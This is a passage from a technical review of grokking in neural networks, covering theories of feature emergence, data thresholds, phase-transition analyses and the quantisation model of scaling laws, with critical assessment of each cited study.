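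Near n_c, where the two circuits are about equally efficient, the theory allows either one circuit to dominate or a mixture of the two with middling test accuracy. Varma and colleagues call the mixed outcome semi-grokking. They trained ten networks at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, or 12% to 16% of the table. At least six of the 200 runs clearly ended with middling accuracy, 83% in one example. Many others stayed at similar levels for millions of passes through the data before generalising completely. Varma and colleagues suspect that many of the semi-grokked networks would also have generalised completely with more training. If so, the plateaus are pauses in a slow process rather than a balance between two circuits, and the evidence for semi-grokking is much weaker than for ungrokking.

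A run on a small dataset can also fail to generalise because it is too short, and n_c is well below the smallest dataset on which anyone had demonstrated grokking at the time. Ungrokking doesn't require waiting for the generalising circuit to form, because the network starts with it. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) treats n_c as the counterpart of a data threshold measured in networks with 12,000 parameters, but a threshold found by training from scratch may be higher than n_c.

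The theory relies on weight decay. Varma and colleagues speculate that gradient descent has a similar effect, which would explain why some networks grok without weight decay. They give no way to calculate n_c, which varies between runs, probably because some sets of frequencies are more efficient than others.

### How the labels reach the hidden layer

*Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (Tian, 2025), which appeared at a conference in 2026 under the title *Li₂*, derives a data requirement from the equations of training. Tian's network is much like Gromov's, with one hidden layer, a squared activation and squared-error loss. Its training has three stages. First, in the lazy regime, the output layer fits the training answers using random hidden features. Then each hidden neuron learns a feature independently of the others. Finally, the neurons influence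 each other.

The first stage matters because it creates the signal for the second. Let F be the table of hidden activations, with one row per training example and one column per neuron. Y holds the correct answers as ones and zeros, and V is the matrix of output weights. Tian subtracts the average from each column of F and Y. The signal that reaches the hidden layer is then

G = (Y − FV)Vᵀ,

where the bracket is the remaining error. At the start V is small and random, so G is noise. Gradient flow then moves V in the direction FᵀY. After a short time t, V is roughly tFᵀY and the error is still close to Y, so

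G ≈ t·YYᵀF.

Before the averages are subtracted, an entry of YYᵀ is 1 if two examples have the same answer and 0 otherwise. The signal therefore pushes a neuron to respond similarly to 6 + 8 and 5 + 9, which both equal 14. Each column of G depends only on its own neuron's activations, so the neurons learn independently.

Once V fits the answers, the error and G both vanish, unless weight decay prevents an exact fit. With weak weight decay in a wide network, G settles at a multiple of λYYᵀF. This leftover error also drives learning in Pracher and colleagues' theory. Weight decay thus acts as a learning rate for the hidden features, which is consistent with the inverse law for the delay. But the formula requires the activations to be almost uncorrelated, both between neurons and between examples. Tian found correlations of at most about 8%, though even small correlations can add up across some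 2,000 neurons.

Xu (2026), in *Feature Repulsion and Spectral Lock-in*, repeated Tian's main experiment with p = 71, 2,048 neurons and 40% of the pairs. With weight decay λ = 0.0002, test accuracy passed 50% after a median of 102 passes through the data. Without weight decay, it never did. Reducing λ to 0.00005 raised the time to 312 passes, and a single run at 0.00001 took 1,527. That last fivefold reduction in λ increased the time by a factor of 4.9, very close to the inverse law. Raising λ from 0.0002 to 0.0005 made no difference, so something else determines the time when weight decay is strong.

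### The energy each neuron climbs

In the second stage, training changes a neuron's input weights w so as to increase an energy function,

E(w) = ½ Σ (z_c − z̄)².

Here z_c is the neuron's total activation over all training pairs whose answer is c, z̄ is the average of these totals, and the sum runs over the answers. A neuron has high energy if its total activation differs strongly between answers. Tian fixes the length of w at 1 to represent the effect of weight decay.

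On the full table, a linear neuron has no energy at all. The pairs with a given answer contain every first number once and every second number once, so all the totals are equal. A squaring neuron with weights u_a for the first number and v_b for the second has the activation

(u_a + v_b)² = u_a² + v_b² + 2u_a v_b.

The first two terms again add up to the same total for every answer, and only the product distinguishes between answers. Now split the weights into waves. Let α_k be the share of the squared length of w that lies in frequency k of the first number's weights, and β_k the corresponding share for the second number's. For odd p, and leaving out the constant parts, the energy is

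E = p Σ α_k β_k.

For a given total share s_k = α_k + β_k, the product is largest when the two are equal, which gives E = (p/4) Σ s_k². (Tian's values are a quarter of these because the proof drops the factor of 2 in the product term. The peaks are in the same places.)

The shares s_k add up to 1, so giving the whole share to one frequency yields E = p/4, while dividing it equally between two yields p/8. Moving a small share ε from a single frequency to another multiplies the energy by about 1 − 2ε. Each frequency therefore has a local maximum, and Tian proves that there are no others. These maxima are equally high, so the random initialisation determines which one a neuron reaches, as in the competition between frequencies described earlier. The phases do not affect the energy, which fits the random phases in Gromov's solution.

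These features also partly support the idea that generalising takes fewer neurons than memorising. Tian proves that 2p − 2 suitable neurons can reproduce the whole table, at least if their weights may be complex numbers. For p = 71 that is 140 neurons, compared with 5,041 if each neuron stored one pair.

### Why about p log p examples are enough

With a training fraction f, each answer keeps about fp of its p pairs. The exact number varies by roughly √(fp), so some answers are over-represented and others under-represented, by a relative amount of about 1/√(fp). This unevenness distorts the energy function. Tian bounds the relative distortion by a constant times √(log p/(fp)), where the logarithm appears because the bound has to cover all the frequencies at once. Since the energy drops at a fixed relative rate away from a peak, the peak survives if the distortion is below some constant. That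 requires fp ≥ C log p, or

n = fp² ≥ Cp log p.

A simpler requirement gives the same order of magnitude. A network can hardly learn to give an answer it has never seen, and if pairs are drawn at random, it takes about p log p of them before every answer has probably occurred at least once.

The required fraction is C(log p)/p, which falls as p grows. The table uses natural logarithms and first sets C = 1.

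| p | Pairs in the table | p log p | (log p)/p | Scaled to 20% at p = 127 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 529 | 72 | 13.6% | 71% |
| 71 | 5,041 | 303 | 6.0% | 31% |
| 127 | 16,129 | 615 | 3.8% | 20% |

From p = 23 to p = 127, the number of examples rises 8.5-fold but the table grows 30-fold, so the fraction falls by a factor of 3.6. The theory determines this trend but not the constant C, so the fourth column is not a prediction of the actual threshold. The last column uses a value of C that matches one of Tian's experiments, in which networks trained on 20% of the pairs for p = 127 could either generalise or memorise. That experiment required about five times as many examples as the formula gives with C = 1.

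Tian tested the trend with 2,048 neurons, η = 0.0005 and λ = 0.0002, averaging over 20 random seeds. The training fraction at which test accuracy jumped from near zero to near 100% fell as p grew, following the predicted curve. This held for prime and composite moduli and for tables of other operations, including some where the order of the inputs matters. The results are good evidence that larger tables need a smaller share of their pairs, but weaker evidence for the logarithm, because (log p)/p is hard to tell apart from p^(−3/4) between p = 23 and p = 127.

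Even when a peak survives, training may not reach it. With few examples, the energy function has further peaks at features that fit only the training pairs, and these can be higher. In the experiments with p = 127 and 20% of the pairs, learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002 led to Fourier features, while 0.005 led to memorising features with much higher energy. According to Tian, small steps keep a neuron on the slopes of a Fourier peak, while large steps can carry it over to a higher peak. Tian observed the same tendency near the boundary for p = 23 and p = 71. The amount of data a network needs therefore depends partly on the learning rate, whereas in Varma and colleagues' theory it depends only on how efficient the two circuits are.

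Tian's theory also distinguishes two kinds of memorisation. In ordinary grokking, the output layer overfits random features, and the hidden layer improves later. With too little data, the hidden layer itself learns memorising features, and further training doesn't help. The theory also explains ungrokking, because removing examples changes the shape of the energy function after a network has settled on a Fourier peak. It doesn't model the time between stages, so it predicts whether a network can generalise but not the delay.

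### When the neurons interact, and why Muon helps

If each neuron climbed the energy function independently, many would learn the same frequency and some frequencies might be missed. Two effects counter this in Tian's third stage. The signal G gains a term that pushes neurons with similar activations apart, and once the network has learned some frequencies, the energy function keeps peaks only at those it has not yet learned.

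Xu checked a sign rule behind the first effect on the 200 most similar pairs of neurons. Agreement rose from 86.5% early in training to 98.5%. The rule is an algebraic identity that holds for any set of activations, so the shortfall from 100% must be numerical error, and the agreement does not show whether repulsion matters in practice. The typical similarity within these pairs actually rose from 0.20 to 0.64. With 2,048 neurons and only 35 frequencies, many neurons have to share a frequency.

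Covering all the frequencies is harder in a narrow network, and Tian uses this to explain why Muon, a recent alternative to Adam, can work better. Muon rescales each update to a weight matrix so that all its independent directions have equal strength. If many neurons are already moving towards one frequency, their shared direction no longer dominates the update, and directions that fewer neurons follow make up more of it.

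Tian calculates the benefit in a simplified model where neurons learn one after another and each lands on a peak at random. Collecting all L peaks is then like collecting a full set of cards from random packets. If this takes T neurons on average without Muon, it takes at most about

2⁻ᵃT + (1 − 2⁻ᵃ)L

with it, where a is a number above 1 that describes the spread of the initial weights. For 35 equally likely frequencies, T is about 145, and with a = 2 the formula gives 63. In Tian's experiment with p = 71 and few hidden neurons, Muon reached a lower test loss than Adam. The calculation concerns the number of neurons, though, and does not imply that Muon needs fewer training examples.

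### What a network needs if its features stay fixed

*Why Do You Grok?* (Mohamadi, Li and colleagues, 2024) argues that many kinds of network fail to generalise at first because of a symmetry. Before training, nothing distinguishes the real addition table from one with its numbers shuffled. A fixed kernel with this symmetry depends only on whether two inputs have the same first number or the same second number. It captures the similarity between 5 + 9 and 5 + 8, but not between 5 + 9 and 6 + 8, even though the latter two have the same answer.

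A kernel method's predictions are combinations of n fixed functions, one for each training example. Because of the symmetry, the method would have to do equally well on every shuffled table, and n functions cannot approximate so many different tables unless n is at least a constant fraction of all the pairs. Mohamadi and colleagues prove that below that fraction, the expected squared error is at least half that of a model that always outputs zero. This bound does not prove that accuracy must also be low, because a model can have a large squared error and still give the right answer the highest score.

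Networks that have left the lazy regime can generalise from less training data. Mohamadi and colleagues consider networks that fit the training data while keeping their largest weight small, as AdamW tends to do. They analyse two versions of the task. In classification, the network receives a and b and outputs one of p answers. In regression, it receives a, b and c and outputs whether a + b = c, so there are p³ possible inputs. The table compares their results with Tian's, omitting constants and, for the small-weight networks, logarithms.

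| Setting | Examples needed | Share of all inputs | Fall in that share from p = 23 to p = 127 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed kernel, either version | a constant share | constant | none |
| Small weights, regression | p² | 1/p | 5.5-fold |
| Small weights, classification | p^(5/3) | p^(−1/3) | 1.8-fold |
| Tian's Fourier peaks, classification | p log p | (log p)/p | 3.6-fold |

The first row gives a lower limit, which further training cannot overcome while the kernel stays fixed. The other rows give sufficient amounts. Limiting the size of the weights limits how many different functions a network can represent, so a network that fits enough examples is unlikely to be wrong elsewhere. The regression and classification results are in different units, because one classification example contains as much information as p regression examples. Their proofs also use different methods, and the one for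 classification gives a weaker guarantee. Tian's requirement is lower than p^(5/3) because it ensures only that the useful peaks exist, while Mohamadi and colleagues guarantee the accuracy of every small-weight solution that fits the data.

Kumar and colleagues found that their networks grokked only when trained on an intermediate amount of data. For modular addition, this intermediate range should widen as the modulus p grows, because the share of pairs that a fixed kernel needs to generalise stays constant while the share that a small-weight network needs shrinks.

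Mohamadi and colleagues trained two-layer networks on 2p^(5/3) pairs for several values of p. The networks generalised and, as the theory assumes, their largest weight did not grow with p. Their kernel hardly changed until they had fitted the training pairs, then changed a great deal. The same happened in a one-layer transformer. This supports the claim that the early failure to generalise happens in the lazy regime, but it does not measure the constant share of all pairs that a kernel needs. The results also do not show whether fewer than 2p^(5/3) pairs would be enough for a network. Tian measured where generalisation begins, and if the share of pairs needed follows (log p)/p, then p^(5/3) pairs is more than a network needs for large p.

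## Grokking as a phase transition in statistical physics

The jump in test accuracy at the threshold training fraction counts as a phase transition only if it sharpens as the system grows. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends testing this with an order parameter other than test accuracy, since the theory has to explain test accuracy. Several groups have tried to derive such a transition or find one in experiments.

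### How noise leads to a free-energy curve

Physicists usually derive phase transitions for systems in equilibrium, where random motion has gone on for so long that the statistics no longer change. Training can reach a similar state if one adds noise to gradient flow:

dθ/dt = −∇L(θ) − λθ + noise

This rule is called Langevin dynamics. Without noise, the weights would come to rest at one point. With noise they keep moving, and after a long time the probability of finding them at the setting θ is proportional to

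exp(−[L(θ) + ½λ|θ|²]/T),

where the temperature T measures the strength of the noise. The most likely settings have a low loss and a small weight norm.

To simplify this distribution, one chooses an order parameter Φ and, for each value of Φ, adds up the probabilities of all the settings that share it. In a large system the total is typically proportional to exp(−d·F(Φ)), where d measures the system's size and F is the free-energy curve. F is low where the loss is low, and also where many settings share the same Φ.

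Suppose F has two minima, one 0.01 lower than the other. At d = 100 the lower one is e¹ ≈ 2.7 times as likely, and at d = 1,000 it is e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000 times as likely. So if a small change in conditions makes the other minimum lower, a large system moves to it. This is a first-order transition. In a continuous transition, a single minimum moves gradually away from its old position.

Water vapour in a closed cylinder goes through a first-order transition when a piston compresses it. The pressure rises until liquid and vapour are equally favourable, and then droplets form. The vapour condenses gradually as the piston moves, because if it all condensed at once, the pressure would drop and the liquid would no longer be favourable. The free-energy minima of the liquid and the vapour stay level until no vapour is left.

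### One variable per neuron

*Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, by Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, derives a transition of this kind for networks with one hidden layer. In the first of its two models, the inputs are lists of d random numbers, and the target depends on one direction w*, the "teacher":

y = z + ε(z³ − 3z), with z = w*·x

The network sums the outputs of N neurons, each of which computes the S-shaped function erf(w·x). A network with fixed features learns the linear part of the target easily but needs on the order of d³ examples to learn the cubic part.

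In a wide network, the neurons affect each other only through the whole network's average error. Each neuron's weights then follow their own probability distribution, whose negative logarithm combines a penalty on large weights with a reward proportional to the square of the overlap between the neuron's output and the remaining error. This reward closely resembles the energy function in Tian's theory.

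The error and the distribution of the neurons depend on each other, so Rubin and colleagues look for a self-consistent solution. They start from a trial error, calculate the distribution of the neurons, and average over it to get the network's kernel. Kernel regression then gives the network's predictions and a new error, which must equal the trial error. In this model the error always has the form bz + c(z³ − 3z), so only b and c are unknown.

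The only property of a neuron that matters is its overlap with the teacher, Φ = w·w*. For the initial weight scale in their experiments, the free-energy curve is

F(Φ) = Φ² − (2u/π)·R·(b − 2cR)², with R = Φ²/(2 + 2Φ²).

The interaction strength u combines the other settings:

u = n²A/(T²dN)

Here n is the number of training examples and A sets the typical size of the output weights. More data, less noise and fewer neurons each make u larger.

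When u is small, the Φ² term dominates and F is lowest at Φ = 0, where neurons have no overlap with the teacher. A neuron with a larger overlap uses the curved part of erf, whose cubic component has the same sign as the target's if ε is negative. This strengthens the term that lowers F. At ε = −0.3, two new minima near Φ = ±1 become as low as the one at Φ = 0 when u reaches about 30.2.

This leads to three phases. Below the critical u, all the neurons fluctuate around zero, although they vary somewhat more along the teacher direction than those of a random network. Above it, some neurons specialise, taking values near ±1, while the others stay near zero. Rubin and colleagues compare the specialised neurons to droplets. As more neurons specialise, the remaining error shrinks and so does the benefit of specialising, which keeps the minima equally deep. In the third phase, all the neurons have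 specialised.

Experiments testing the theory used N = 700, n = 3,000 and d = 150, with at least four networks trained on each of 50 random datasets. For these settings, u = 30.2 corresponds to T ≈ 0.18, and the networks began to learn the cubic part at about that noise level. As the model grew to 16 times as many neurons, the change became sharper and the measured distribution of Φ moved closer to the predicted curve. The listed noise levels are 0.05 apart, so the experiment shows only that the transition lies between about 0.15 and 0.2. Even so, this is a phase transition in the physicist's sense, because the theory defines a large-system limit and the measurements approach it as the system grows.

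A network with fixed features would need about half a million examples to learn the cubic part, but these networks began to learn it with 3,000. Neurons that align with the teacher to fit the linear part also help fit the cubic part.

### The condition for modular addition

The second model is Gromov's network, trained on the full addition table for a prime p. By symmetry, the error is always the target multiplied by a single number a, which is 1 before the network has learned anything. The weights again split into frequencies. If r is the squared magnitude of one frequency, taken as equal for both input numbers, its free-energy curve is

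F(r) = r − ua²r² + (γ/3)r³, with u = 2Ap²/(NT²).

The first term comes from ordinary weight decay and the second from the reward. The third is an extra penalty of strength γ on the sixth power of the frequency magnitudes. Without this penalty, F would decrease indefinitely as r grows.

The transition begins when a second minimum touches zero. Dividing F by r leaves 1 − ua²r + (γ/3)r², which just touches zero when

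ua² = 2√(γ/3).

Rubin and colleagues used p = 401, N = 1,000, A = 0.000002 and γ = 0.0001. With a = 1, the condition puts the start of the mixed phase at T ≈ 0.236, and their numerical solution puts it at about 0.227. In the mixed phase, lowering the noise raises u, and the error a falls just enough to keep ua² at the threshold. They report that this phase ends at T ≈ 0.175, where a is about 0.7. The end point is less reliable than the start because their formula for a omits a factor of 4p² that appears in their derivation of the reward.

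Rubin and colleagues compared this model with Gromov's results instead of training networks to test it. They found that neurons at the new minimum have the same cosine-shaped weights, with the same freedom in the phases. This supports the model's description of the features but not the location of the transition. The threshold also depends directly on γ, and standard training has no such penalty. Rubin and colleagues report similar behaviour with a more natural sixth-power penalty on the weights themselves.

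### What the equilibrium theory leaves out

The theory describes how networks after unlimited training depend on the amount of data, the noise and the width. It does not include training time, so it cannot predict a grokking delay. Its main approximation also replaces sums over the training examples with averages over all possible inputs, which removes any difference between training and test error. Training and test error are also the same for modular addition, because the network trains on the whole table. In these calculations, Rubin and colleagues use "grokking" to mean a sudden drop in error as the settings change.

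They acknowledge this and add an experiment with a finite training set of 600 examples. When they reduced the width from 2,800 neurons to 700, the new minima appeared in the distribution of Φ. The narrowest networks also generalised late, after a long period in which the test loss stayed flat or rose slightly. The transition and the delay therefore occur in the same networks, but the theory predicts only the transition.

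*How to explain grokking* (2024) uses entropy, the logarithm of the volume of parameter settings in a region, to explain why the delay grows so steeply as data are reduced. After memorisation, noise moves the weights at random among settings with zero training loss until they reach the large region around the general solution. Each additional training example rules out a share of the memorising settings, so the entropy of the starting region falls roughly linearly with the number of examples. If the escape time grows exponentially with that entropy, it falls exponentially as data are added. Power and colleagues' measurements near the threshold fit this pattern. The argument explains the shape of the curve but does not predict its slope.

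### Escape from a metastable state

A system can stay in a higher minimum, which physicists call metastable, long after a lower one has appeared, because it first has to cross the barrier between them. In *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026) propose that the grokking delay is the time it takes for noise from small training batches to push a network over such a barrier.

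They use a linear network with three layers. If the data contain a feature with strength q, and the network represents it with strength s, that feature contributes

½(s − q)² + (3λ/2)s^(2/3)

to the total loss. Close to s = 0 the weight-decay term rises more steeply than the error falls, so a network that ignores the feature is at a local minimum. The mean escape time τ from a minimum behind a barrier of height ΔE should follow

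ln τ = ln τ₀ + ΔE/T,

where T is proportional to η/B and B is the batch size.

Ersoy and Wiesner first trained networks with weight decay strong enough to remove one of two features, then lowered λ to 0.32. This left the networks in a trap, and they took about 5,500 passes through the data to recover the feature. When both features had been removed, recovery took more than 10,000 passes. Networks started from ordinary random weights needed only about ten, so the delay in the other runs came from how they were prepared. In another run that started in a trap, with only 25 training examples, test error stayed well above training error for about 1,500 passes and then fell sharply. Training error never reached zero, because a linear network cannot memorise this kind of noisy data.

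To test the escape formula, they varied the learning rate η tenfold while keeping the batch size B at 64, so they did not test how the escape time depends on batch size. The logarithm of the escape time was nearly linear in B/η (R² = 0.991). The slope implies a barrier of 0.15, compared with the value of about 0.003 they calculated from the loss. They attribute the difference to the many other directions in which the weights can move. However, their correction for those directions is proportional to T, and the formula divides it by T, leaving a constant that shifts the line but cannot change its slope.

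At q = 0.8 and λ = 0.32, the loss formula gives a barrier of about 0.03, ten times the reported figure. It also gives a total loss of 0.34 with the feature and 0.32 without it, so the supposed trap is the lower minimum. Stronger weight decay raises the barrier in this formula, which should lengthen the delay before generalization, but in most grokking experiments it shortens the delay. The results show that noise can help networks escape an artificial trap, but they don't show that networks in ordinary grokking experiments are trapped.

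### Grokking as the relaxation of a glass

Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* that grokking resembles the slow relaxation of a glass, with no barrier between memorisation and generalisation. A liquid that cools too fast to crystallise becomes a glass, a disordered solid that slowly moves towards a more stable arrangement. In their analogy, training loss is the energy, memorisation is the fast cooling and generalisation is the slow relaxation.

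They estimated the entropy at each combination of training loss and test accuracy, using a sampling method that records the combinations it has visited and pushes the weights away from them until the record becomes an estimate of the entropy. This took 60 million updates for a one-layer transformer trained on half of the pairs for addition modulo 67.

Zhang and colleagues found no entropy barrier between memorising and generalising. Such a barrier would make weight settings with intermediate test accuracy rarer than memorising ones. At low training loss, the settings with the highest entropy also generalised well, and their test accuracy varied continuously with the loss. Training with AdamW followed a path far from these settings, through states with low training loss and poor test accuracy. When the researchers held the weight norm at 30, the path came close to the high-entropy settings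 and the delay in generalising largely disappeared.

They also built an optimiser, WanD, that adds noise and steers away from training losses it has already visited. With WanD, the network generalised after about 2,000 steps, roughly as fast as with AdamW, but test accuracy rose with almost no delay after training accuracy. The weight norm rose to about 175, further evidence that generalisation doesn't require a low norm. WanD is sensitive to its settings and becomes unstable near generalisation.

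Zhang and colleagues conclude that grokking is not a first-order transition, but this is too strong as a reply to Rubin and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues define energy as the training loss without weight decay, so they did not measure the same free energy as Rubin and colleagues. In Rubin and colleagues' mixed phase, neurons specialise a few at a time, so the network's output can change continuously even though each neuron has two separate minima. A sample sorted by test accuracy could miss those minima. Equilibrium curves are also smooth in any finite network. Finally, Zhang and colleagues studied only one modulus.

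Their results challenge the noise-driven account more directly, because their networks still grokked when trained on the full set of examples at every step, which eliminates batch noise. The glass analogy attributes the slow relaxation to small gradients, but it doesn't give a formula for the length of the delay either.

### Testing for a transition with finite-size scaling

Physicists cannot simulate an infinite magnet, so they simulate finite magnets of several sizes and check whether the results change with size as they would in a phase transition. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this method, called finite-size scaling, to neural networks learning addition.

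They used the modulus p as the system size and kept the network the same, a two-layer transformer with η = 0.0005 and λ = 1. The order parameter m is based on the variance of the network's internal representations of held-out pairs. It is the logarithm of the variance along the five strongest directions divided by the variance along all the others. m is high when a few directions account for most of the variance, so it measures structure without using test accuracy.

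They then varied the training fraction f at each modulus, with 50 random starting points per setting, and calculated a quantity called the Binder cumulant:

U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩/(3⟨m²⟩²)

The angle brackets denote averages over the runs. If m is the same in every run, U is 2/3. If a fifth of the runs have m = 1 and the rest have m = 0, U is about −0.67.

Near a continuous transition at f_c, U should depend on the system size p and the training fraction f only through the combination (f − f_c)p^(1/ν), where ν is a constant. This combination is zero at f = f_c for every p, so the curves of U against f for different moduli p should all cross there. The curves have no common crossing point in a smooth crossover, which stays gradual however large the system gets.

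The next check is how much m varies between runs. The peak of this variation keeps growing as a power of the size at a transition but levels off in a crossover. The final check is for a first-order transition, in which runs near the threshold should fall into two distinct groups and U should have a deep negative minimum.

The first sweep covered 13 moduli from 53 to 251. m rose more steeply as p increased, and the main set of crossings clustered around f = 0.39, with no significant drift. In a finer sweep, with moduli up to 397, the crossing was at 0.418 and the spread of the estimates fell from 0.057 to 0.019. A power law fitted the peak variation much better than a curve that levels off. Bi and colleagues list four results that would have counted against a transition, none of which occurred: no sharpening, drifting crossings, variation that levels off, or a crossing that disappears in the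 finer sweep.

They could not determine the type of transition. In the finer sweep, U had negative minima at the two largest moduli, as in a first-order transition, but the runs did not split into two groups. Estimates of 1/ν ranged from 0.5 to 3, so the data do not yet determine how fast the transition sharpens.

This is the best evidence that grokking in an ordinary transformer has the size dependence of a phase transition. Žunkovič and Ilievski's exact exponents describe only sharpness in time within one run, and Levi and colleagues showed that steep accuracy curves can come from a threshold on a smoothly falling error. But the transition may partly reflect the length of training, since the larger tables may have needed more data because they had fewer passes through the training set. Every run stopped after at most 40,000 steps, with 512 examples per step. At f = 0.4, this is about 18,000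 passes for p = 53, but only 325 for p = 397.

That would also help explain the disagreement with Tian's theory, which predicts that the critical fraction should fall about fivefold over this range, whereas it stayed near 0.4. Repeating the sweep with longer runs at larger p would show whether the crossing stays in place. The experiment also used only one random training set for each combination of p and f, so the variation between runs doesn't reflect the effect of drawing different examples.

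### Avalanches in the gradients

Some systems reach a critical state without anyone tuning them, which physicists call self-organised criticality. For example, if sand falls slowly onto a pile, the slope steepens until further grains set off avalanches of all sizes. *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (Wang, 2026) reports signs of self-organised criticality in the gradients of networks that grok.

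Wang places a network's parameters on an artificial random graph. Any parameter whose gradient is among the largest 10% passes 30% of that gradient to its neighbours, which may then pass some on. The size of the avalanche is the number of these events. Wang fits the size of the largest avalanche to N^D, where N is now the number of parameters, and interprets the exponent D as an effective dimension.

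The first experiment used XOR, which outputs 1 when its two binary inputs differ and 0 otherwise. In networks with 81 to 2,001 parameters, D rose from 0.90 before the networks learned the task to 1.20 afterwards. But XOR has only four possible inputs, and the networks trained on all of them. Because no examples were left unseen, the experiment showed a sudden improvement in training accuracy, not delayed generalisation.

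A companion study, *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (Wang, 2026), trained transformers on addition modulo 59, with a fifth of the pairs held back. In this study, D fell from 1.12 before grokking to 0.92 after. Wang concludes that D crossing 1 in either direction is the sign of grokking. This makes the claim harder to refute, because the original pattern and its opposite now both count as support.

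The method itself also largely accounts for a value of D near 1. Every avalanche starts with a tenth of the parameters active, so its size grows roughly in proportion to N even if the gradients are random. Wang's tests with random gradients gave D ≈ 1. The evidence for criticality therefore depends on small departures from 1. The first study also used the redistributed gradients in its training updates. Leaving them out changed D by up to 0.14 for modular addition, compared with a change of 0.20 at grokking.

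The measurements may still have a practical use, because D already differed, 100 to 200 passes before test accuracy rose, between networks that later grokked and those that did not. However, the two groups did not contain the same network sizes. D is also limited as evidence of a phase transition because calculating one value requires networks of many sizes, so Wang's results cannot show whether the change in D becomes sharper as networks grow.

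## From many small tasks to smooth scaling laws

Theories of grokking try to explain why a network's accuracy on one task can jump. But the average loss of large networks trained on varied data usually falls smoothly, roughly as a power of the number of parameters or training examples. Researchers call this pattern a scaling law. Both can happen if the data contain many small tasks and the network learns each one abruptly, but at a different time.

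### Five hundred parity tasks

In sparse parity, the kind of ones-and-zeros task that Pearce and colleagues used, a network must determine whether a few fixed bits in a random string contain an odd number of ones. If three bits matter, a network that has found only two of them can still only guess, so the loss hardly changes until it has found all three. With 100 bits, there are 161,700 possible triples.

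Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, combined 500 such tasks. Each input starts with 500 control bits, exactly one of which is on, and that bit selects which three of the other 100 bits determine the answer. Control bit k is on with a probability proportional to k^(−1.4), so the most common subtask occurs about 25 times as often as the tenth. In networks with one hidden layer, the loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, generally earlier for more common subtasks, while the average loss over all subtasks fell smoothly.

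### The quantisation model

Michaud and colleagues suggest that language has a similar structure. Their quantisation model assumes that knowledge comes in discrete skills, or "quanta", which a network either has or lacks, and that the network learns the most frequently used skills first. It also assumes that the share of examples that need skill k follows a power law,

fₖ = k^(−(α+1))/ζ,

where ζ makes the shares add up to 1 and α is a positive constant, unrelated to the output scale of lazy networks. Suppose each example needs one skill, and learning that skill lowers the loss on the example from b to a. After n skills, the average loss is

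L = a + (b − a) × (fₙ₊₁ + fₙ₊₂ + …).

Replacing the sum with an integral gives

L − a ≈ (b − a)/(αζ) × n^(−α).

So the excess loss, the part that further learning could remove, falls as a power of n, the number of skills learned. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the total number of parameters N, and the excess loss falls as N^(−α).

To derive how loss scales with data, Michaud and colleagues assume that a network learns a skill only if the training set contains at least τ examples of it. They cite grokking as a precedent for such a threshold. A training set of D examples contains about D·fₖ examples of skill k. The last skill to reach the threshold, skill n, satisfies D·fₙ = τ, so n grows as D^(1/(α+1)) and the excess loss falls as D^(−α/(α+1)). The excess loss scales with training steps by the same exponent if the time to learn skill k is proportional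 to 1/fₖ.

If α = 0.5, ten times the parameters gives ten times as many skills and cuts the excess loss by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. Ten times the data gives only 10^(2/3) ≈ 4.6 times as many skills, because each new skill is rarer than the last, and cuts the excess loss by a factor of about 2.2.

The parity networks followed these laws only approximately. At α = 0.4, the predicted exponent for training steps was 0.29, but the measured exponent was 0.45. Rare subtasks took less time to learn than expected, with learning time growing as fₖ^(−0.81). This explains only part of the gap, raising the predicted exponent to about 0.35. The limited number of subtasks may also contribute, because the sum over unlearned subtasks stops at 500 and so shrinks faster than the formula assumes. For data, the measured exponents were higher than predicted when α was small, but the number of subtasks learned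 did grow roughly as D^(1/(α+1)).

### Looking for skills in a language model

Michaud and colleagues then examined Pythia, a family of language models of different sizes. Across the first six models, the average loss fell with an exponent of 0.083, so a tenfold increase in parameters reduced it by about 17%. They left out a seventh, larger model that did not fit the trend. With α = 0.083, the predicted exponent for training steps is 0.077, but the exponents measured from the training curves were between 0.037 and 0.06.

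Language models predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For some tokens, the loss dropped at one model size. For most, it fell at several sizes, which Michaud and colleagues interpret as a sign that those tokens depend on several skills. This interpretation makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because enough small steps can reproduce any smoothly falling curve. The researchers acknowledge that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation. They also had only one run per model size, so some of the sudden drops could be noise.

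To find the skills, they took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly, and calculated the gradient of the loss for each. If two predictions rely on the same part of the network, their gradients should point in similar directions. They then used an algorithm to group the tokens by the angles between their gradients. Many of the clusters made sense, such as one consisting of predictions that continued a numerical sequence.

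If the clusters are skills, their sizes should follow the power law. Michaud and colleagues expected a slope of −1.08 on logarithmic axes and measured −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. But their method gave about −1.1 for a parity network whose true slope was −1.4. That error is nearly twice the discrepancy in the language model, so the agreement is weak evidence. The method also assigns each token to a single skill, although most tokens seem to depend on several.

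Later methods look for sudden improvements during training instead. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) split changes in the loss along different directions in parameter space and found groups of examples that improved together, in arithmetic and English.

### Why rare skills take less time than expected

In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on two parity tasks, one ten times as frequent as the other. If learning time were inversely proportional to a task's frequency, the rarer task would take ten times as long to learn. It took only about twice as long, and it began to improve rapidly only when the network had finished learning the more common one. They call this the Domino effect and explain it with three models, each simpler than the last.

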